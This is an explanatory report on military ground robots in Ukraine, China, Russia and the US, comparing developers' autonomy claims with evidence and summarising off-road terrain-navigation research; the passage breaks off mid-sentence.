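# Autonomous combat robots: what they are claimed to do, what the evidence shows, and what humans still decide

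## What combat robots are and how they are controlled

A combat robot on land is a vehicle with no crew aboard that an army uses in or near the fighting. Soldiers and manufacturers usually call it an "uncrewed ground vehicle", or UGV. "Ground robot" means the same thing. These machines may have wheels, tracks or legs, and either a person or software may steer them. Bomb-disposal teams have used simple ones for decades, and the war in Ukraine made them ordinary front-line equipment. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026.

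The term "combat robot" is a little misleading, because most of these machines haul things rather than shoot. The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore says that only "a very small number" of its vehicles work in combat roles, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*. In April 2026, the RAND commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) described ground robots as "mostly still remotely operated", although the word "robot" suggests a machine that runs itself.

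### The parts of a ground robot

The chassis is the body, with its motor and running gear. *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (Hinton, 2023), a survey by a serving army officer, describes machines ranging from the size of a shoebox to many tonnes in weight. Wheels are quick and easy to replace, but shrapnel punctures them. Tracks grip rough ground better but are awkward to refit once they come off. Legs can manage stairs and very steep slopes, though wheels and tracks are faster over most surfaces. Power is a tight limit. According to Hinton, the THeMIS, a robot about the size of a small car, ran for an hour and a half on its battery and 15 hours with its diesel engine. Electric drive is nearly silent and gives off little heat, while an enemy can hear an engine and see its heat on a thermal camera.

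Combat robots usually sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light to build a three-dimensional map. They usually find their position by satellite navigation, and an inertial unit tracks their motion, which helps when the satellite signal is weak. The onboard computer combines these readings to estimate where the robot is and what is around it. On more autonomous robots, it also plans the next move. A robot that someone steers from a few metres away may need none of this equipment.

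Every type of communications link between a robot and its operator has a weakness. An enemy can jam radio. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming but limits the robot's range, and RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough terrain can cut it. Units therefore use more than one kind of link. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, a reporter's account of a ground-robot company in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, describes a delivery robot with 16 connection points that automatically switches to whichever works best.

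The operator station, at the other end of the link, can be anything from a wired hand controller to a tablet in the back of an armoured vehicle. Operating a robot often takes more than one person. The 92nd Brigade's crew, for example, has a driver and a co-pilot who navigates. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025) describes a "one robot, two soldiers" problem from several field experiments, in which running the robot took more human effort than the robot saved.

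The last part is the payload, which is whatever the chassis carries to do its job: a cargo basket, a stretcher, a radio relay, mine-clearing gear, a camera mast or a remotely fired machine gun. When a brochure calls a vehicle "multi-role", it is nearly always because the vehicle can carry different payloads. Tencore's TERMIT carries at least three types of weapon, and the company sometimes sees videos in which Ukrainian troops have swapped in a weapon station of their own. The 92nd Brigade welded a hook to one of its TERMITs and uses it to tow broken-down robots home. None of these changes makes the vehicle any better at finding its way, so the "multi-role" label doesn't indicate how much the vehicle does without its crew.

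### Teleoperation, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot continuously over a communications link, as with a radio-controlled toy car. The military operator, however, is usually out of sight of the vehicle and sees only what its cameras or a drone overhead show. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches and can step in, much as a driver watches the road while the car keeps its lane and distance on a motorway. Full autonomy means that nobody is watching or able to step in. This is very common in everyday devices, such as a thermostat in an empty house.

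Many military machines fall somewhere between remote control and self-driving. Some follow a crewed vehicle or a walking soldier. Others drive between waypoints an operator has marked on a map, avoiding obstacles on the way.

The thermostat example comes from Scharre (2015), *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, which argues that calling a whole machine "autonomous" is meaningless until one names the task. A self-driving car steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person still picks the destination. Scharre's argument also separates autonomy from risk, since a toaster and a landmine are equally simple and equally unsupervised once someone has set them going, but their risks are very different. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, similarly treats mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and the machine's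 monitoring of its own health separately.

So one robot can be at several levels at once. Luber and Navas say that reconnaissance and armed robots typically drive themselves to a vantage point, where a human operator takes over the sensor or the weapon. A soldier steers the 92nd Brigade's delivery robot, but it changes radio links automatically.

Writers use "autonomous" for very different machines. Luber and Navas count a vehicle as autonomous if it performs "some or all aspects" of its operations without direct human input. Read literally, that might include the link-switching delivery robot. Hinton doesn't call even a machine that makes a series of its own decisions "fully autonomous", because a human gave it the objective. Both definitions are workable, but a headline about an "autonomous robot" could be based on either, and the reader can't tell which without finding out exactly what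 the machine did.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role rather than the machine's ability. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines three of them. With a human in the loop, the machine does something, then stops and waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but the person can intervene and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene.

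"On the loop" means supervised autonomy, and "out of the loop" means full autonomy. Teleoperation is the extreme case of "in the loop", because the robot does nothing unless an operator is working the controls. A ground robot's supervisor needs a working link to stay on the loop. If the signal drops and the robot keeps driving, the supervisor is out of the loop until the signal returns, even if the manual classes the robot as supervised. A robot built to halt when the signal drops stays under human control but is left stationary in the open.

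American policy applies the same phrases only to weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's definitions, which depend on who selects the target. A weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a guided missile that flies itself to a tank counts, because a person chose the tank. A human on the loop can monitor the weapon and halt its attack. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, and its requirement for "human judgment" over force is a separate legal matter. A statement that a robot "keeps a human in the loop" may therefore apply only to its gun and not to its driving.

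### The decisions in one supply run

A platoon dug in eight kilometres beyond the last point a truck can safely reach might radio for water, batteries and ammunition. Without a robot, Bidochko explains, the load moves from truck to pickup, then to an all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and then onto soldiers' backs. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian reconnaissance a pattern to notice. With a robot, a person or a machine still has to make seven decisions between the order and the robot's return.

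1. The goal. Does the robot go at all, and if so tonight or tomorrow, with what aboard, and to which dugout?
2. The route. The road is fast and enemy drones patrol it. The track through the wood is slower, and the signal may fail under the trees.
3. The next few metres. Left or right of the puddle, and at what speed? This question comes up every second or so for the whole journey.
4. The response to an obstacle. A fallen power line lies across the track. The robot can stop, go round, push through or wait for help.
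5. The response to an enemy. Something is buzzing overhead. Before anyone can choose between freezing, hiding and hurrying on, someone has to judge whether the drone is hostile.
6. The use of force. A cargo robot has nothing to fire. On an armed one, this is the decision whether to shoot, and at whom or what.
7. Turning back. With one track damaged and three kilometres to go, is the load worth the vehicle?

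Readers can test any claim that a robot carried out a mission "by itself" by asking, for each item on the list, whether a person or the robot decided it.

People controlled nearly every part of the 92nd Brigade's run. The company debated sending a robot for a wounded man, ruled it out for that night and resupplied the front line instead. One soldier, Vitalik, drove the robot while another, Serhii, navigated, and it reached the front in less than an hour. Russian jamming often knocks out satellite navigation, so the unit's operators find their way by trees, towers and roads, using the picture from a small drone.

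Accounts from autumn 2026 describe ground robots that steer themselves. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering. Auto24's October 2026 article *Водитель в зоне риска больше не нужен* ("A driver in the danger zone is no longer needed") reports that AI drove nearly all of a 20-kilometre route on a supply mission by Ukraine's Lava regiment, and concludes that the operator's job is shrinking towards a dispatcher's. This is a real change, because steering is the decision that keeps an operator at the controls for the whole trip, and RAND's commentary had treated self-driving as something ground robots did not yet do. It affects the third decision on the list, and perhaps part of the fourth. In Mukhina's account, people had scanned the route in advance, and the crew watched for mines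 and Russian drones during the drive.

### Why the ground is harder than the air

In 2015, Scharre wrote that large military aircraft could already take off, fly from point to point and land on their own while a human made the mission-level decisions. He judged that ground vehicles could follow a leader or drive under supervision, but could not yet find their way through cluttered terrain without a communications link. Ground robots meet obstacles every few metres, far more often than aircraft at height, and RAND points out that infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that stop wheels and tracks.

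Much of the difficulty is in identifying the ground. Sensors have trouble distinguishing a wet surface from a puddle, or a puddle from a deep hole, because water looks different depending on the angle, surroundings and weather. Dust, smoke, rain and mud degrade cameras and lidar. Lidar and radar also emit signals that an enemy can detect, so using them may make a robot easier to find. A shelled field lacks the edges, junctions and rules that help a robot navigate city streets, and new craters can appear within a week.

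The usual remedy is to slow down. Hinton cites a study in which one wheeled military vehicle drove itself at up to 2.8 metres per second (about 10 kilometres an hour) on unstructured ground, and he warns that advertised top speeds far exceed what is possible in complex terrain. His figures are three years old, and the autumn 2026 runs show that the software has improved since then, at least on a route that people have mapped first.

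Hills, buildings and trees can block the signal between a low vehicle and its operator. The THeMIS of 2023 had a line-of-sight control range of up to 1,500 metres. The 92nd Brigade gets a range of about 7 kilometres from its network of relays, and up to 30 kilometres when a small aircraft carries a transmitter. Eugene, a company commander in the brigade, recalled guiding another unit's robot, with a casualty aboard, using only the Starlink satellite service. The connection dropped every five metres, he said, and it took two and a half hours to travel 1.7 kilometres. Autonomy would make robots less dependent on the signal, but it needs a lot of computing power. An onboard computer raises the price of a vehicle that the enemy may well destroy, while a robot that relies on a computer elsewhere still needs the signal.

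### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' statements show what a company is building and how it wants to describe it. They are weak evidence of who decided what, and weaker evidence of who did something first. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a maker's claim to a world first. In an interview published on 11 November, the same company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first, and had not named a unit. Auto24 had already credited the Lava regiment with a world first in October. The company and Auto24 may be counting different things.

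Experiments measure one ability under known conditions, and the results apply only to those conditions. Hinton cites one study in which software detected vehicles 97.25% to 99.5% of the time and another, using different methods, in which accuracy was above 85%. Simulations let researchers repeat a mission thousands of times and vary one thing at a time, but the simulated enemy behaves as the programmers assumed. Field trials test a real machine on real ground, where observers can count interventions, the times a person has to correct the robot or take over. But nobody is trying to destroy the robot, and staff are usually close by.

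Only combat reports describe robots facing an enemy who is trying to stop them. But the units that supply these reports have reasons both to publicize results and to withhold them, and reporters are more likely to hear about missions that succeeded than ones that failed. The company commander said the casualty on that 1.7-kilometre drive got through by luck, and he estimated that 95 out of 100 similar missions would fail.

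## What developers and armed forces say the robots can do

In 1997 the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which works out how the Army will fight in future, published a list of abilities it wanted. One was an "autonomous unmanned capability", on the ground or in the air, that would "evaluate data received, develop courses of action consistent with the commander's intent" and then use weapons to reach the commander's objectives. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) quotes the entry in full.

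Such a machine would make six of the seven decisions in a supply run, and a person would choose only the goal. But the Army did not claim to have one. It wrote the list to guide laboratories and companies, and it used the future tense, saying the new force "will control terrain" and reduce the risk to soldiers.

The committee wanted to know what this meant for Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan at the time for a networked family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It "could find no specific operational requirements" for the ground robots. The Army had specified how fast they should drive themselves over different classes of terrain, but not what the committee called tactical behaviours. For these, a robot would have to reason about terrain, including vegetation, buildings, mines and weather, and use that knowledge, together with the positions of friendly and enemy forces, to choose a manoeuvre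 and stay hidden. It would also have to sense threats early enough to avoid them. These abilities are close to the modern description of a robot that recognises the ground, picks a route and gets in among the enemy, but nobody had yet asked for them in detail when the committee listed them.

The National Research Council concluded that soldiers would have to control ground robots "for the foreseeable future", and that the issue would be how many soldiers each robot needed.

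In April 2002 the programme's lead contractor asked industry for three ground robots: a scout that a soldier could carry, a one-ton "Mule" for reconnaissance or transport, and a six-ton armed vehicle with missiles and a gun. The Mule became a family of 2.5-ton vehicles, one of them armed. Soldiers were to operate the armed version's sensors and weapons remotely, so even the plan fell well short of the 1997 wish. The Army cancelled the armed Mule, the last of the family, in July 2011 because of doubts about its mobility.

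### Claims about finding a route

Developers now most readily claim that their robots can navigate on their own. Norinco, China's largest maker of land weapons, is selling four-legged "robotic wolves" abroad. Once given a mission, they can "autonomously plan routes and avoid obstacles", according to a China Daily article republished by Asia News Network as *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). Zeng Kan, the project manager, said a wolf can run for at least two hours on a battery, carry 25 kilograms and climb steps 30 centimetres high. The article gives no information on how far a wolf has travelled on its own, over what terrain, or how often a person had to take over. Janes reported that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, made the same claim about route planning for a 15-kilogram robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia.

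A Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025 described Norinco's P60 as a military vehicle capable of "autonomously conducting combat-support operations" at 50 kilometres per hour, and as "powered by DeepSeek", the Chinese AI company. Asia Times traced the vehicle to Landship, a self-driving firm in Chongqing. Norinco showed it at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025 under a different name, CS/VP16B. Landship said it had combined its civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

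That does not explain which part does what. Self-driving software can steer a vehicle without a language model, and a language model can summarise reports or interpret typed orders without controlling the steering. So a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" may use it for very little of the driving. A Landship white paper promoting military uses of DeepSeek listed getting the company's R1 model to run on Huawei's computing platform for "assisted decision-making" as a goal for March 2025, the month after the fair. The vehicle in Abu Dhabi may have used other hardware, but the date suggests that this part of the work was at an early stage. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had built all the products in the records it reviewed. Neither article describes a drive with measured results or identifies who sets the P60's task.

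Rostec, the Russian state arms corporation, has made a similar claim for a vehicle called Udar. Its executive Bekkhan Ozdoyev told the news agency TASS that Udar "will be capable of moving on the battlefield autonomously". *New Defence Order. Strategy* carried the report under a heading about a vehicle "to fight on its own", but Ozdoyev described only autonomous driving. In his account, sensors feed a planning system that works out a route taking account of the terrain, and the developer had "tested the possibility" of this on a prototype.

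American researchers have tended to describe combat use as a future capability. John Rogers of the Army Research Laboratory told Steve Crowe of The Robot Report that a combat vehicle able to manoeuvre by itself at the pace of battle "will enable powerful new tactics". He added that unforeseen conditions might still require teleoperation, and that the vehicle could learn from those episodes. The laboratory did claim a present capability for one experiment, held in a mock village at a Marine base in 2019. The U.S. Army's *Army research tackles tough terrain for Soldier-robot teams* describes a system that lets a robot operate "autonomously and reliably" among small buildings and dirt roads. This claim is much narrower than Rogers's and easier to check because it concerns a specific setting.

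The Estonian company Milrem has avoided committing to one level of autonomy. AFCEA, an American association for military electronics, lists the tracked Titan, which Milrem co-developed, among robots that offer options "from remote controlled to fully autonomous". This means that the Titan accepts different control systems, but it doesn't show how well the robot drives under any of them.

### Claims about approaching and fighting the enemy

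Chinese state media make the boldest claims about combat. In August 2025 they said the army's armed robot wolves were designed to "stealthily approach enemies", fire precisely and work in rough terrain, according to *Dogs of war* (2025), an AFP report published in The Star. The evidence was a video, and a longer version of the AFP report, on SpaceWar, describes clips of a wolf walking into smoke with a rifle on its back and of wolves climbing stairs and attacking dummies. The clips cannot show stealth because dummies don't look for the robots.

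By March 2026, a CCTV documentary series was making a larger claim, presenting the wolves as a pack with a collective sensing network. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* called this a "shared brain" that allows the robots to "make decisions together rather than waiting for individual commands". Norinco was more restrained in its own account, published two days later, which said that after a wolf locks on to a target, it sends the information to its controllers and waits for permission to fire. Hu Te, a soldier who took part in a Chinese exercise, said he had "commanded and operated the robot wolf" there for the first time, according to Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves*.

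These accounts may be compatible, since robots could share a map and coordinate which of them goes through each door while a soldier still approves each shot. The name also covers more than one product, since Defense Mirror attributes the robot in the exercise to a different state company, China South Industries. But the documentary gives viewers a very different impression of who is in charge than Norinco gives its customers.

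Zou, Li and Yang (2015), who all worked at an institute of the Chinese arms industry, wrote in *军用机器人的研究和应用* ("Research and application of military robots") that military robots can carry out close reconnaissance, stealthy raids, the clearing of fixed points and the delivery of supplies, among other missions. Their definition of a military robot includes remote-controlled machines as well as autonomous ones, so their statement does not necessarily mean that robots can raid enemy positions without a soldier steering them.

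According to DefenceTalk, the army's Eastern Theater Command made a vaguer claim in 2020, promoting a thigh-high tracked robot that can cross complicated terrain, observe the battlefield and provide "ferocious firepower". The National Interest's *Robot vs. Robot War* used "semi-autonomous" in its headline, but the article said it was "not clear if the robot is merely remote-controlled".

China's army has reasons to publicise such machines before they are ready. Official policy is to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", as quoted in FDD's *China's War Wolves* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, and footage of robots at work lets the army show progress. Soldiers did practise with the robots in exercises in summer 2026. *Робопси та безпілотники попереду, далі – піхота* ("Robot dogs and drones in front, then the infantry"; Matusiak, 2026) describes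 a training assault on a town in which machines scouted and crossed the dangerous stretches ahead of the troops. The army's caption for a video released in August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), refers to "manned-unmanned coordination", a claim about teamwork, and makes no claim about the robots' independence.

Russian planners are more open about the limits. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotisation of the battlefield"), a March 2026 presentation by the think tank CSR North-West, says robots extend reconnaissance and logistics. It predicts "exponential" growth in reach once armies overcome the limit on "objects per operator". The National Research Council identified the same problem 24 years earlier.

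### Humanoid robots

The newest claims are about humanoid robots. On 4 December 2026, ahead of the Zhuhai air show, Chinese media released footage of an adult-sized humanoid in a helmet and body armour, crawling and working alongside three robot wolves. CCTV said prototypes existed for engineering, chemical and nuclear defence, and reconnaissance, and expected such robots to take over soldiers' tasks in dangerous areas. Park (2026) reported this in *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업* ("Crawling and working with wolf robots") and noted that nobody had disclosed whether any combat unit had the humanoid. Matusiak, writing the same day, pointed out that the robot repeats an operator's movements and is not a fully autonomous soldier.

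A demonstration for army cadets in Nanjing worked the same way, according to NextGen Defense. A person wore a motion-sensing device and the robot copied each action. AI reportedly handled the copying, which is hard to do well because a robot has to keep its balance while imitating a body with different weight and joints. But the person still chose each action, so this was teleoperation.

The Chinese army is nonetheless seriously interested in humanoid robots. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, found records of military institutions testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and the technology to train them. The investigation, as To Vima published it, found no indication that any active Chinese unit had an armed humanoid. According to TechSpot, one Chinese research paper described an imagined operation in which six robots of different types cleared a building with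 troops, floor by floor, and its writers expected the equipment to be ready in five to ten years.

Ukraine began its own programme in July 2026, when the Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, announced a grant competition for humanoid robots at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the task was to find solutions that would "help hold the first line", as reported in Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*. The head of Brave1, Andrii Hrytseniuk, promised only that "at first these will be simpler robots". The ministry listed humanoids among several technologies, including laser air defence and radars, that would share only a little over 100 million hryvnias.

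By September Fedorov had left the ministry and launched an "Army of Robots". It aims to put a humanoid into combat within six months and take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). RAND's April commentary had already discussed robots capturing a Russian position, so Fedorov may mean something larger or more repeatable. Both goals provide little evidence of what any existing robot can do.

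The American company Foundation sent its humanoid robot, the Phantom MK-1, to Ukraine in March 2026. The company's managers judged that the robot had proved capable of relieving soldiers of some dangerous transport tasks. RBC-Ukraine also reported that it can carry 20 kilograms, is not fully protected against water and has a weak battery, which are serious limits for a machine meant to carry things through wet trenches.

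### The claims side by side

The table gives the verb in each claim, translated where necessary, because the verb often shows whether the speaker is describing what a robot can do now or what they hope it will do.

| Capability | Who claims it | Verb | Evidence offered | Human role in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate data, develop courses of action | US Army, 1997, in National Research Council | "will" | None; it is a requirement | Commander sets the intent; supervision left out |
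| Combat support at 50 km/h (P60) | Norinco, 2025, in The Jerusalem Post | "capable of" | Vehicle at an arms fair, press statements | Left out |
| Plan routes, avoid obstacles (robotic wolf) | Norinco, 2026, in Asia News Network | "can" | Specifications, but none for route planning | People give the mission and approve fire |
| Approach enemies by stealth (robot wolf) | Chinese state media, 2025, in The Star | "designed to" | Video with dummies | Left out |
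| Decide as a group (wolf pack) | CCTV, 2026, in eWeek | "allowing them to" | Television documentary | No individual commands needed |
| Move autonomously (Udar) | Rostec, in New Defence Order. Strategy | "will be capable of" | Developer's tests on a prototype | Left out |
| Manoeuvre at the pace of battle | US Army researcher, in Crowe | "will enable" | Laboratory research | Teleoperation in unforeseen conditions |
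| Replace soldiers in dangerous areas (humanoid) | CCTV, 2026, in Park | "would be able to" | Training video | Left out; an operator's movements guide it |
| Take over dangerous transport (Phantom MK-1) | Foundation, 2026, in RBC-Ukraine | "proved capable of" | Trial in Ukraine, judged by the maker | Left out |

Foundation is the only claimant in the table that cites its robot's work in a war zone, and it says the robot carried loads there. The claims about stealth and group decisions are based on television footage.

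### What "autonomous" can mean

In October 2026 the Chinese company Kestrel Defense posted a video of a robot dog climbing out of an infantry fighting vehicle. In *Шаг к автономной "стае"* ("A step towards an autonomous 'pack'"), published in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Seledtsov (2026) wrote that the robot "now acts autonomously" because soldiers no longer have to help it out and put it in its starting position. "Autonomously" here means without physical help from soldiers. The video doesn't rule out that a soldier off camera was steering the robot.

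The US Army has used "autonomous" for two different abilities. In the 2002 study, "autonomous mobility" means getting from point A to point B with little or no help. Someone chooses the two points, software plans a rough route from a map before the robot leaves, and the robot uses its sensors to correct the route on the way. This is close to following waypoints. The "autonomous unmanned capability" of 1997 was supposed to work out a course of action and use force. Building a robot with the first ability leaves most of the work on the second undone. The ambiguity mostly helps sellers, because buyers and readers tend to assume the more impressive meaning.

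### One robot for every job?

Many of these claims describe one machine that can do several jobs. In its 2001 minimum requirements for Future Combat Systems, the US Army asked for a light "Mule-like" robot that would carry soldiers' loads, evacuate casualties, recharge batteries, deliver ammunition and scout dangerous areas. A versatile robot is useful to a unit that has room for only one, and a shared design simplifies spare parts and training. Supporters of humanoid robots take this argument furthest. CCTV argues that a robot with human proportions can use existing buildings and equipment, so an army would not have to design a new machine for each task.

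The argument against using one vehicle for every mission is that it has to meet the hardest demands of all of them. The National Research Council's committee rated each type of robot's need for various technologies from 0 (none) to 5 (high). A supply robot that follows or leads troops scored 1 for both mission planning and tactical skills, while a team of robots that hunts and attacks the enemy scored 5 for both. A single robot built for both jobs would therefore carry expensive planning software, and the sensors to go with it, on every trip to deliver water, and the army would lose all of that if the robot were lost on the way.

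AFCEA noted in an older article that designers of a combat robot for several environments have to cope with soft sand, swamp, and radio links that fail in jungles, deep valleys and cities. Each solution adds weight or cost, and some conflict with each other. For example, armour helps a robot survive an assault but makes it worse at crossing mud.

Humanoid robots are heavy and expensive, need frequent recharging and often struggle to keep their balance, according to a Ukrainian assessment reported by Gwara Media. Amir (2026) argued in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that battlefield conditions favour much simpler machines that can be mass-produced. Euromaidan Press likewise wrote "wheels still win" in the headline of *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. Future versions may solve the battery and balance problems, but a walking robot with dozens of joints seems unlikely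 to become as cheap as a wheeled one.

Manufacturers seem to design robots for specific roles. Norinco offers three robot wolves, one each for attack, reconnaissance and supply. Russia's Nerekhta robot comes in transport, artillery-reconnaissance and combat variants, according to Mönch's *Applications and Developments Proliferate in Tandem*. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) describes assault, supply and evacuation tasks in the war spread across "a growing number of UGV types".

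The objection is much weaker against a plain chassis with interchangeable payloads, such as the TERMIT, because the crew provides the skill for each job. If the robot had to do the jobs without that skill from a crew, each new role would require its own software and tests, and a good record of hauling ammunition would be no evidence that it could scout.

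## Experiments on recognising terrain

University laboratories publish the kind of test figures missing from Norinco's claims about its robotic wolf, and defence agencies fund much of their work. Their experiments concern traversability, or how safely and easily a given vehicle can cross a given patch of ground. Most of the experiments represent traversability as a costmap, a grid in which each cell holds an estimate of how difficult or risky that patch is to cross, and use software to search the grid for an easy, safe path. On a supply run, a costmap would help a robot decide where to put its wheels in the next few metres, how to get round an obstacle, and sometimes which route to take. A person chose the goal in all the driving trials below.

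### From sensor readings to a costmap

A lidar scan is a cloud of points in three dimensions, and cameras add colour to it. As the robot moves, software estimates its motion and lines up each new scan with earlier ones, so the map keeps ground that has passed out of view. The software then sorts the points into square cells. *Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a map 10 metres across with 10-centimetre cells. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 metres with 40-centimetre cells, for a faster vehicle that has to look further ahead.

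Zhu and colleagues calculate three numbers from the heights of the points in each cell. The slope is the angle between the vehicle's upright axis and a line perpendicular to the ground, measured over a square half a metre wide. The flatness is roughly how far the points scatter above and below an even surface. The height difference is the gap between the highest and lowest points. Gravel has little slope but scatters the points, while a kerb shows up as a height difference in a single row of cells.

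An image-recognition network then labels the surfaces in the camera picture as grass, trail, rock and so on, and the software copies each label to the matching cells. The last step combines everything into one cost per cell. An engineer can do this with a weighted sum that adds a set amount for each degree of slope, another for a bush, and a prohibitive amount for a tree trunk. But when Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) built such a costmap for comparison in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, they found that the best weights differed from site to site.

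### Grass, water and mud

Tall grass and walls both appear in lidar data as an upright mass of points, so a robot that judges terrain by shape alone may refuse to cross grass it could push through, even if the soil underneath is smooth. It may also drive into a pond, because the water's surface is flat and a costmap that uses only slope and height rates it as excellent ground.

Surface labels solve both problems, but they fail when two patches with the same label behave differently. Zhu and colleagues give the example of dry and wet mud, which can have the same shape or appearance but may differ in whether they can hold a vehicle's weight. Similarly, a vehicle can flatten some bushes but not others. No list of labels is likely to be detailed enough, and somebody still has to decide how strongly the vehicle should avoid each labelled surface.

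### Learning from jolts

A robot can also learn from its own experience how difficult ground is to cross. *How Does It Feel?* (Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest illustration. It used about five hours of recordings from an all-terrain vehicle on rough ground. The cameras filmed each patch of ground before the vehicle reached it, and the inertial unit then recorded how hard the patch shook the vehicle. Software matched the two by position, which gave each two-metre square a roughness score without anyone labelling it. A neural network then learned to predict the score from the patch's colours and heights and the vehicle's speed. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

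The score is

c = ∫ S(f) df, from f = 1 to f = 30 hertz,

where S(f) is the strength of the vehicle's up-and-down acceleration at frequency f. It adds up all the shaking between one and 30 vibrations per second. Guaman Castro and colleagues chose this range because it agreed best with people's opinions. Three people rated 220 short drives from 1 to 5, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.66 with the score, which is a reasonable match but leaves plenty of disagreement.

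The predicted cost of crossing terrain also depends on speed. On one 200-metre trail, the average predicted cost rose from 0.093 at 3 metres per second to 0.201 at 7. A costmap of this kind therefore describes one vehicle at one speed, and a heavier robot or one with damaged suspension would need new data.

The researchers also tested the method at a fork in a forest trail, using a large wheeled robot called a Warthog. They scattered small logs, leaves and rocks on the left branch and cleared the right one. A labelling system would have labelled both branches "trail". The standard software, which detected only obstacles, took either branch. The robot with learned costs consistently took the clear one.

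The vehicle learns only about ground it has driven over, so it has no data on obstacles such as trees. Guaman Castro and colleagues therefore added a second layer that marked anything above a set height as impassable. On their long courses the limit was half a metre, so the vehicle would again treat taller grass as an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues later rebuilt the method in a simulator and reported that it reached the goal in 29% of runs on a steep hill, against 100% for their own method. They may have left out the second layer, because they also reported that in their simulated forest the rebuilt method drove straight for the goal without considering obstacles.

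On real ground, the learned costmap needed fewer interventions than the standard software on all three long courses: 3 instead of 7 over 400 metres, 7 instead of 11 over 950 metres, and 6 instead of 9 over 3,150 metres. The 57% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from the shortest of these courses. Across all three, interventions fell from 27 to 16, a 41% reduction.

### Choosing the next few seconds of motion

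A costmap doesn't steer anything. That is the job of a local planner, a program that decides the vehicle's next few seconds of motion and then, a fraction of a second later, decides again. In most of these experiments it works by trial and error inside the computer. The planner makes up a large number of possible sequences of steering and speed, and uses a simple model of the vehicle to work out where each one would lead. It then gives each path a total cost:

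J = (sum of the costs of the cells crossed) + K × (distance still to go at the end of the path).

The constant K sets how much roughness the robot will accept to get closer to the goal. The planner picks the path that best balances the two, or blends several good ones. The robot drives the first part of that path, and the planner then repeats the process with new sensor data.

Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, used a planner that looks four seconds ahead in 16 quarter-second steps. On a recent laptop, it could compare about 204,000 candidate paths per decision and make 80 decisions a second. Its new feature was a model of how the vehicle's body rolls and pitches on its suspension, with a heavy penalty for any path likely to tip the vehicle over. Older planners assume that all four tyres stay on locally flat ground, so they miss rollovers caused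 by bumps.

The researchers ran 9,900 simulated trials at 5 to 10 metres per second. Wherever there was a clear difference between the planners, the vehicle rolled over less often with the new one. They then made 48 runs in a full-size Polaris vehicle at 4 to 5.5 metres per second, 24 with each planner. The new planner had no failures and the older one had one, when the vehicle slid off course after a ridge and headed for some trees. A difference of one failure is too small to show which planner is safer on real ground, so the case for the new planner depends mostly on the simulations.

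The vehicle also did not have to recognise any terrain, so the experiment tested its driving skill on known ground. The researchers had made a three-dimensional model of the hill in advance from drone photographs, and people had marked the obstacles by hand. The only sensor in use was a satellite and inertial unit that gave the vehicle's position to within about four centimetres. At the front, jamming could make that position unavailable.

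### Learning from satellite images and old tracks

A local planner's distance term pulls the robot towards the goal even when the way ahead is a dead end. The planner can't detect the dead end until it appears on its small map. Viswanath and colleagues, at Texas A&M University and the US Army Research Laboratory, addressed this by giving the robot a much larger costmap made from overhead data.

The dataset combines satellite images, lidar height measurements taken from aircraft, and the roads, trails and waterways on the public map OpenStreetMap. Its evidence of where vehicles can go comes from satellite-navigation tracks uploaded by the public, excluding tracks that looked like walking. It covers 299 scenes, about 1,244 square kilometres, and includes 1,130 kilometres of driving. About two thirds of that distance is more than five metres from any mapped road or trail, so the network could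 learn more than how to follow roads.

A track proves that a vehicle got through, but ground without one may also be passable, because people don't drive on most passable ground. Viswanath and colleagues therefore count unvisited ground as unknown. If the network treated all of it as impassable, it would learn where drivers like to go and rule out nearly everywhere else.

In training, the network pays a penalty when it gives a low score to a cell on a track. Ordinary training would also penalise every high score elsewhere. Here the software first subtracts the part of that penalty that probably comes from good ground that nobody happened to drive on:

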